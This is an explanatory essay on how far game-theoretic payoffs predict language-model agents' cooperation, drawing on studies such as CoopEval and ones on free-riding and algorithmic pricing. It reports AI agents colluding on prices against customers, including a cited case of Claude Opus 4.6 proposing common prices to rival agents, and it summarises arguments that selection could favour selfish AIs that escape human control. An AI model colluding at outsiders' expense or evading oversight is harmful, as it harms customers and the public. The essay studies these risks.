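# Limits of predicting language-model agent behaviour from game-theoretic incentives

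## What game theory predicts and how language models are trained

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result also depends on what the others choose. Economists and political scientists use it to forecast behaviour by writing down what each party gains from each outcome, then working out what someone who wanted the largest gain would do. Researchers now apply the same method to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) reads a description of a situation and picks an action. One such forecast concerns whether AI agents that compete for supporters in public argument will become extreme if extreme positions win more supporters.

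Extremity is the distance of a stated position from the centre of a fixed opinion scale. It does not depend on angry or populist wording, since an agent can argue angrily for a centrist position. The forecast that competition will make agents more extreme can fail in two ways. First, competition may not reward extremity. Under the median voter theorem, the best-known result on the subject, two candidates competing for votes both end up in the middle. Second, competition may reward extremity, but the agents may not respond to that reward. Small games with a few numbers are the easiest way to study whether agents follow their payoffs, because it is clear which choice earns more.

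### A single round

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners that gave the game its name. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1984 book on cooperation, and several experiments on language models have used the same ones. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

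| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

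Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the argument for defecting holds even if each player knows only its own payoffs.

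### Repeated rounds

When a game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in later rounds. How strongly that threat deters defection depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose two players know that their game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there is no later round in which to punish anyone, so both defect as they would in a single-round game. In round nine, both know that round ten will bring defection whatever they do now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the first. Each player ends up with 10 points, where steady cooperation would have brought 30. Defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach,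 including points that actual play never reaches. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on this ten-round game, with the payoffs and the number of rounds in the prompt and neutral letters in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Game theory predicts that every model will defect in every round.

That chain of reasoning depends on each player's confidence in the other. The economist David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that when players are unsure what kind of player they face, cooperating can be rational for much of a game with a known end. People behave somewhat as if they had such doubts. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) pooled data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and added a new one. Players learned to cooperate up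 to some round and defect from then on, and with practice the first defection came earlier. So people move towards the prediction, but slowly enough that some cooperation could survive long experience in the paper's simulations when the payoffs favoured it.

Now let the end be unknown. After each round the game continues with probability δ. Suppose the other player follows the strategy that economists call Grim: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever. Cooperating with such a player earns 3 in every round, an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 5, then 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

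3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A survey of experiments on people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gives the general threshold as g/(1 + g). Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs above g is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, and the threshold is again one half.

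A prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gives models a 70 per cent chance of another round. With those odds and the payoffs in the table, steady cooperation with a Grim player earns 10 points on average, while immediate defection earns about 7.3, so an agent that cares only about its own points has good reason to cooperate.

The general result is the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, or another round is likely enough, any feasible average payoff that gives each player more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium outcome. This includes the payoff from constant cooperation, but constant defection is also an equilibrium, as are patterns in between. The theory therefore allows cooperation in open-ended games but does not predict it. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and more than 2,400 people. In their seventh repeated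 game, players opened with cooperation 49 per cent of the time where cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14 per cent of the time where it could not. The rates varied a great deal among the games where it could.

An unknown end can support cooperation only if the players know of no round by which the game must stop. If both know that the game cannot last beyond round fifteen, backward induction starts from round fifteen and runs as before, even if the game will probably stop sooner. Research on language models has already gone wrong on this point. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects its authors' own earlier release, which had measured models' cooperation against the backward-induction prediction. Every game ran for fifteen rounds, but the prompts showed only the number of the current round and gave no hint of when play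 would stop. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through the last round. That can be equilibrium play for players who think another round is likely enough, so the paper withdraws the comparison. Researchers need to check what the agents knew about the end before they treat a high rate of cooperation as a departure from theory.

### What a forecast from payoffs assumes

To predict an agent's behaviour from a payoff table, one has to assume that the agent wants the stated payoffs, understands the game, and expects the other players to want their own stated payoffs and understand the game too.

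In game theory, an agent wants its payoffs by definition, because a player's utility function represents that player's preferences over outcomes (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). Typing "5 points" into a prompt does not define a model's preferences in this way, so whether the points match what the model pursues has to be tested. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation among language models, by instructing each model to maximise its own total points. They note that game theory takes an agent's utility to capture everything the agent cares about, and that without this assumption their games would not be dilemmas.

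Suppose an agent values its own points plus a fraction w of the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so cooperation is better when w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperation is better when w exceeds 1/4. For an agent with w above 2/3, cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. The agent's preferences define a different game from the one in the prompt, and an observer who knew them could have used game theory to predict its behaviour correctly.

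Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, worked out that one action was dominant but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in a game like matching pennies, where an opponent gains by guessing correctly, but it doesn't help a player who has a dominant action.

How much the agent's expectations matter depends on the game. They do not matter in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The ten-round argument assumes that each player is sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure, and so on. In the open-ended game, the best choice depends largely on expectations, since the best reply to a Grim player may be cooperation while the best reply to a constant defector is defection. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, and an opponent who must be one or the other, cooperating is the better choice if the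 player puts the chance of facing Grim above roughly 27 per cent. Two agents with identical wants could therefore act differently because they estimate that chance differently.

People also use equilibrium both as advice on what a rational player should do and as a prediction of what actual players will do, and the two are easy to confuse. A language model that does not behave as predicted may be playing badly, in which case the advice would still be sound.

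### How language models are trained

Game theory assumes that players already have preferences. Developers train a language model in stages, adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights so that the right one would have been more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, mostly of human writing, this produces a system that can continue almost any kind of text. This stage does not reward the model for winning anything. But the text contains economics textbooks that recommend defection and many stories in which people despise a traitor, and the model learns to continue both. The tendencies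 it has at this point are called its pretrained prior, and they do not disappear in later training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the January 2026 document describing the character the company wants its Claude models to have, justifies describing Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly on the grounds that a model trained on so much human writing will probably reason with human concepts unless something steers it elsewhere.

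Fine-tuning is later training that alters the pretrained model, and one form of it uses examples. Developers collect samples of the behaviour they want, typically a request followed by a good answer, and train the model to predict those answers just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. The training objective is to match the examples. If they show a fair and accommodating assistant, the model becomes more likely to write that way, even in a game where accommodation loses points. The examples need not come from people. Anthropic's 2023 *Claude’s Constitution* describes a first phase of training in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own responses using a list of written principles.

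Reinforcement learning, the other main form of fine-tuning, uses scores instead of examples. The model produces several answers, and training changes its weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. In the second phase of the training that Anthropic described in 2023, AI-generated feedback based on the written principles replaced human feedback, and the model learned to choose the more harmless output. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, so the trained model's behaviour reflects both the reward and earlier tendencies. Training does not always produce the intended behaviour. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's post introducing the 2026 document, says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude's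 outputs might not always live up to it.

### Three meanings of "incentive"

People who write that an AI agent "has an incentive" to do something may mean any of three things, each with a different mechanism.

A stated payoff is the points or money an agent will get for each outcome, according to its prompt. In ordinary use the model's weights stay fixed, so receiving a payoff doesn't change the model. If it earns 5 points in round three, the only effect is a line of text in the prompt for round four. Stated payoffs can still change behaviour a good deal, but how the model responds to them depends on its earlier training.

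A training reward is the score a developer uses to update a model's weights. It affects the model's behaviour whether or not a prompt mentions it, even in conversations unrelated to the original task. The training reward can match the payoffs in a game, as when a developer trains a model on the points it wins. It can also conflict with them, as when a prompt offers points for defection to a model whose developer rewarded considerate answers.

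Selection pressure is the tendency of users, firms or markets to keep and copy the models that win and drop those that lose. It can change the overall behaviour of the agents in use without changing any individual agent. Evolutionary game theory models this with the replicator dynamics, in which each type's next share of the population is its present share multiplied by its score and divided by the population's average score. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, and they are paired at random for single rounds of the game above, cooperators average 1.5 points, defectors 3, and the whole population 2.25. The cooperators' share falls from a half to a third after one step and to about 18 per cent after two. Tewolde and colleagues ran a calculation of this kind for 1,000 steps on real models' scores, to represent a society whose users move to whichever models perform better.

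The question about extreme positions therefore has three versions. A prompt may promise an agent a point for every follower it wins, a developer may train a model on audience votes, or the public may move to whichever of several finished models it finds most rousing. Evidence on one version does not settle the others. A model that does not respond to points promised in a prompt might change a great deal if a developer trained it on those points, and a market could fill with extreme agents even if no agent in it had ever responded to an incentive.

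## The view that incentives will decide behaviour

Tewolde and colleagues observed GPT-4o working out that one action was dominant and then choosing at random anyway, which gave up points for no benefit. On one view, departures from game theory are mostly mistakes of this kind and will fade for two reasons. Models that reason better will see which action earns more and take it. Users and firms will also drop models that keep forgoing gains, so the agents left in use will behave roughly as theory predicts. The view doesn't imply that agents will always defect, since cooperation is in an agent's interest in many settings.

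### Reasoning and free-riding

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Two studies from 2025 found that these models often cooperate less than ordinary ones.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game, a social dilemma for a group. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping them always earns 50 more. Yet each player finishes with 200 points if all four contribute and only 100 if none do. The prompt set no goal and described everything else, including "preferable strategies", as uncertain.

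GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the researchers made it write five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation fell by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps it contributed in 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. The model's weights did not change, so the difference came from the added reasoning and the prompts that produced it.

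Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from four developers, in this game and in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated.

| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
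| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies enormously. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without special reasoning, and Claude kept cooperating when it used special reasoning. This pattern matters more for the view that training gives models lasting dispositions.

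Better logic can't fully explain why the reasoning models chose the dominant action. That action is dominant only for a player who wants the points, and the prompt didn't tell the models to want them. A careful reasoner that cared about the group would have contributed. In one of the five-step trials, GPT-4o supplied the goal itself, ending its list of steps with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. This still supports the incentive view, because an agent that treats points as its goal without being told to is easier to forecast from a payoff table.

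Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer public goods game, again without stating a goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before the agents shared it. Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer.

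The four ordinary models never free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time, and its written reasoning included the statement "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". OpenAI's o3-mini, which can run at three levels of reasoning effort, free-rode less often: 7 per cent of the time at low effort, never at medium and 30 per cent at high. The rate for o1-preview was 51 per cent, but that figure and the high-effort figure for o3-mini each come from a single run. The results show that some reasoning models free-ride heavily, but not that free-riding rises steadily with the amount of reasoning.

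Groups that free-rode also earned less than groups that cooperated. o1-mini agents averaged 39.8 tokens a round, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while agents running Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 46.8. Li and Shirado found a larger gap when groups of four played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, because it kept its own points and received a share of GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o cooperated less in these groups as the rounds went on.

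### Selection among models

An agent that earns more than its neighbours may spread even if it makes everyone poorer. The selection argument starts from this point, and Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies it to AI in general in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates wherever systems compete and vary, and that AI systems will do both. Species that act selfishly towards other species usually have an advantage over those that act altruistically. Hendrycks expects that AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may likewise be better at persisting, so the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits. If these agents are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

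The argument applies even if no AI system wants to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. People adopt such systems because they are useful, and this reduces human control.

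The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, comparing AI development to domestication. People with foresight choose which systems to keep, and they can select for obedience and harmlessness, as animal breeders have selected for docility. Market competition therefore need not produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be serious if AI systems escaped this supervision and reproduced on their own.

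The reply answers the claim that selection as such favours selfishness well, but it is weaker where the people choosing an agent are not the people it affects. A shopkeeper wants a pricing agent that obeys the shopkeeper, and may be happy to keep one that overcharges customers. What selection favours depends on who selects the agents and which behaviour succeeds where they compete.

### What CoopEval found

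*CoopEval*, the set of tests by Tewolde and colleagues, bears on both halves of the incentive view. It measures whether recent models defect when defection pays, whether they cooperate under rules that make cooperation pay, and what selection would then do to the mix of models. It uses four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.
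- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both start from the lower number, and the player who named it gains 2 while the other loses 2. Undercutting a 5 with a 4 pays 6, a 3 then beats a 4, and the reasoning runs down until both name 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
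- In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half before they split it.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models), the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Every combination of models played every game three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts used neutral labels for the actions and included the instruction to maximise total points.

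In the unmodified games, the five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in roughly 80 per cent of cases. These results extend the 2025 findings but also complicate them, because Gemini without reasoning and Qwen, which is not a reasoning model, defected as reliably as the others. A recent model therefore doesn't need special training in reasoning to defect. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text that earlier models produced while reasoning. If so, the models may have learned to calculate their own gain without writing out the steps. But the prompt for these models included an instruction to maximise their points and the 2025 prompts did not, which may explain much of the difference.

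The researchers then added rules, which they call mechanisms, that allow cooperation to be an equilibrium. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In this prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation with a Grim player then earns 10 points on average, while immediate defection earns 7. Under reputation, players change partners each round but see their new partner's recent history. One version shows only what the partner did, and a fuller version also shows the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

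Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse for a player than defecting, and is sometimes better.

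Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1 because the two transfers cancel. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action. In the experiment, the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on which one to use.

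The table gives average scores across the four games. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics.

| Rule added to the game | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
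| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was, and GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, nearly disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection moved the population almost to full cooperation, and the models that declined were those that failed to cooperate when it would have benefited them. The researchers could not run the calculation for reputation, because a model's score there depends on a changing series of partners and can't be calculated from separate pairings.

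Selection can favour cooperation or defection, depending on the starting mix of agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, suppose half the agents play Grim and half always defect. A Grim player earns 10 against another Grim player and 4 against a defector, an average of 7. A defector earns 7 against a Grim player and 5 against another defector, an average of 6. Grim players therefore become more common. If they had started as less than a quarter of the population, they would have met one another too rarely and died out. The *CoopEval* calculation began with equal shares of six particular models and did not allow new ones to enter. It shows that selection can favour cooperation, but a population that starts with more defectors might produce a different result.

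The scores before selection are harder to explain with the incentive view. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough where the game repeats. Yet contracts recovered about 80 per cent of the possible gain, and the fuller form of reputation recovered only 23 per cent. Low scores are also consistent with equilibrium theory, because everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, but the theory does not explain this ranking.

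Some of the models' responses even went against the incentives. A higher chance of future rounds should make a good reputation more valuable, but in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler form of reputation, raising that chance from 70 to 90 per cent lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, where mutual cooperation yields 2. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Defenders of the incentive view can reply that better models will stop making these mistakes. They may be right, but their claim then relies on a trend rather than on how these models behaved.

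### Restraint towards rivals in pricing

An agent that holds back from competing may still be following its incentives. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this possibility in detail. Two agents running GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or a final period. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

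In a single period of this market, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, and each firm earns 22.29. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92, and each firm would earn 33.75. By the paper's demand formula, a firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 41 for one period. If the rival responds with a lasting price war, the firm gains about 7 once and loses about 11 in every later period, compared with keeping the monopoly price. A patient seller that expects retaliation should therefore keep its price up, for the same reason that a player facing Grim should cooperate.

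The agents kept prices well above 1.47, and there is evidence that fear of retaliation contributed. Fish and colleagues reset completed runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set prices higher by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and rises, as they would if they were punishing cuts and rewarding rises.

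But the agents didn't respond to every change in incentives. In 12 further runs, their prompt included a statement that profit received sooner was always preferable to profit received later. A less patient seller has less to fear from a future price war, so in theory prices should have been lower. The average price was 1.685, against 1.689 under an otherwise similar prompt, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Repeated-game incentives can produce this kind of restraint, but the agents do not seem to have worked it out from the incentives they faced.

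Later work with newer models found the same tendency. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, closer to the monopoly price than to the single-period equilibrium, so better reasoning did not make these agents compete harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers, using a smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek. On average, two sellers settled into sustained high prices after 195 rounds, three after 208 and four after 542. Five sellers did not do so within 1,000 rounds. This fits standard theory, in which collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to gain by undercutting.

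Agents that can talk to each other may collude more openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. According to the report, the model later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

These cases also show that agents can cooperate with each other and still be selfish towards outsiders. Sellers that keep prices high cooperate at their customers' expense. Selecting for agents that cooperate among themselves, as in *CoopEval*, could therefore produce agents that are selfish in Hendrycks's sense.

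### Points in a prompt and survival in a market

Most of the evidence for the incentive view comes from experiments with stated payoffs. In *CoopEval* and the pricing experiments, the prompt also told the agent to pursue those payoffs, so these studies measure how well a model pursues an assigned goal. That is useful because people who deploy agents usually give them goals, but it is weaker evidence of how a model will behave without one. The 2025 free-riding studies did not assign a goal, but they used models from early 2025 or before, and their results depended heavily on which developer had trained the model.

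The selection argument is instead about which models people keep using, and none of these studies measured that. The replicator calculation counts only the models' scores in four small games. Customers also care about price, speed and whether a model can write working code, and a model that is too generous in a prisoner's dilemma may never lose a customer because of it. Selection acts strongly on a trait only if the trait noticeably affects whether people keep using the model.

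Even a customer who cares only about profit could choose either agent, depending on whose profits they compare. When Fish and colleagues matched an agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting against one whose prompt did not, the first agent set lower prices and earned more. But two agents without the mention together earned more than two agents with it. A shopkeeper comparing profits with a rival across the street would switch to the undercutting agent, while a company with shops in many towns might compare whole markets and keep the other. The same problem arises in Li and Shirado's mixed groups, where o1 beat GPT-4o within a group but groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

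Developers also complicate the forecast, because a company that loses customers can retrain its model instead of withdrawing it. The next version's behaviour then depends on the training reward the company chooses, which might be profit, accuracy or audience approval. To test the selection argument directly, researchers would need records of which models users and firms adopted and abandoned, and measurements of how those models behaved when cooperating lowered their own payoff.

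## The view that training gives models lasting dispositions

In Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated and DeepSeek-V3 almost never did. Both models faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs cannot explain the difference. A second view attributes it to training. On this view, the text, examples and rewards a developer chooses give a model dispositions, meaning tendencies, such as cooperating, that persist across many games and payoffs. The strongest version of the view is that a model's developer and training predict its cooperation better than the payoffs do.

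Early experiments had already found models with very different habits. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a player that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Changing the labels, the order of the options and the cover story made little difference, but GPT-4 resumed cooperating when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

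Some other models were more forgiving. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 mostly overlooked defections when the opponent defected less than about 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3, Meta's next model, cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time unless its opponent never defected. All three had the same instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run.

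### Different play under the same payoffs

Affonso provides the broadest evidence for the view, with 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Each trial was a complete game, usually of ten rounds. The prompt gave the model the rules, the payoffs and the history of the game so far, and the model then made a choice. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, themselves and simple programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Nine larger models, which cost much more to run, played only the programmed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy.

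The models were much alike in some kinds of game. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by making matching choices, their success rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for these games and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games that reward thinking several steps ahead about other players. In one such game, players name numbers up to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

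Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The coefficient of variation for the 25 cooperation rates is about 0.5. Affonso compares these rates with a meta-analysis in which people cooperated in about 37 per cent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas. Differences in general skill are unlikely to explain this variation, because the models behaved so similarly in the other games.

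Anthropic's four larger models all fell between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. This is the best evidence that a developer's training can have a consistent effect on its models.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found similar differences in another set of games. They used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, told every model to maximise its total score, and varied the chance that the game would end after each round. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The table shows how often two models cooperated.

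| Chance of ending after each round | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's play changed as theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini's did not. Training may therefore affect how strongly a model responds to incentives as well as how much it cooperates on average. In Affonso's games, too, GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash (50 per cent against 29 per cent). Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, but a gap of 94 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

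The games were also tournaments, in which high-scoring players gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. When the chance of a game ending was 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases. A disposition can therefore override the stated payoffs and still disappear from a population under selection pressure.

### How much the developer predicts

Affonso writes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The cooperation rates for individual models support a more modest claim. Anthropic's six models averaged 60 per cent, Google's six 35 per cent and OpenAI's eight 30 per cent. Differences between these averages account for a little over a third of the variance among the 20 models. Most of the evidence for a developer effect comes from Anthropic's models, since knowing whether a model came from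 Google or OpenAI hardly helps to predict its rate.

Affonso found a similar result when comparing the vocabulary in the reasoning that models wrote while choosing. Anthropic's models used similar vocabulary to one another, and they mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models. OpenAI's models were, on average, more similar to other developers' models than to one another. Excluding Anthropic's models, those from the same developer were no more alike than those from different developers.

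Even among Anthropic's models, the two small Haiku models cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time. Part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from their opponents. After an opponent had cooperated, Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time and Haiku 69 per cent. After a defection, each cooperated about 5 per cent of the time. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50 per cent, partly because Haiku also played models that almost always defect. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and its own response rates had stayed the same, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first instead of 37 per cent, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is rough because opponents also respond to how the model itself plays.

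A single model's behaviour also depends heavily on the game and the opponent. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate varied more across its 72 games (a standard deviation of 34 percentage points) than average rates varied across the 25 models (about 20). This variation is compatible with a disposition such as "cooperate with those who cooperate", but it makes a model's average rate a poor guide to what the model will do in a particular game.

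The study also leaves open whether payoffs matter less than training. All the models faced the same payoffs, so payoffs cannot explain why one model cooperated more than another, but they could explain why each model cooperated more in some games than in others. Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma vary the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 4 points to 7, which would allow a direct test of this, but the main results pool them with six other games.

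Changing the task can reverse which models cooperate more. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on strategies that models wrote to fit an assigned attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral). Neutral strategies from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models nearly all cooperated with one another, with scores from 0.88 to 1. When aggressive strategies met, those from Claude 4.6 never cooperated, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41 per cent of the time. In Affonso's games, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated half as often as the larger Claude models. Anthropic's models may be cooperative by default and still write uncooperative strategies when asked for aggressive ones.

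### The last round

Affonso told the models in the prompts that there would be ten rounds. Game theory predicts no cooperation in the tenth, because players have no later round in which to punish a defection. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for some of the models, pooled across the cooperation games. Seven of these games are prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games, and most of the others also reward players for taking advantage of the group.

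| Model | All rounds | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

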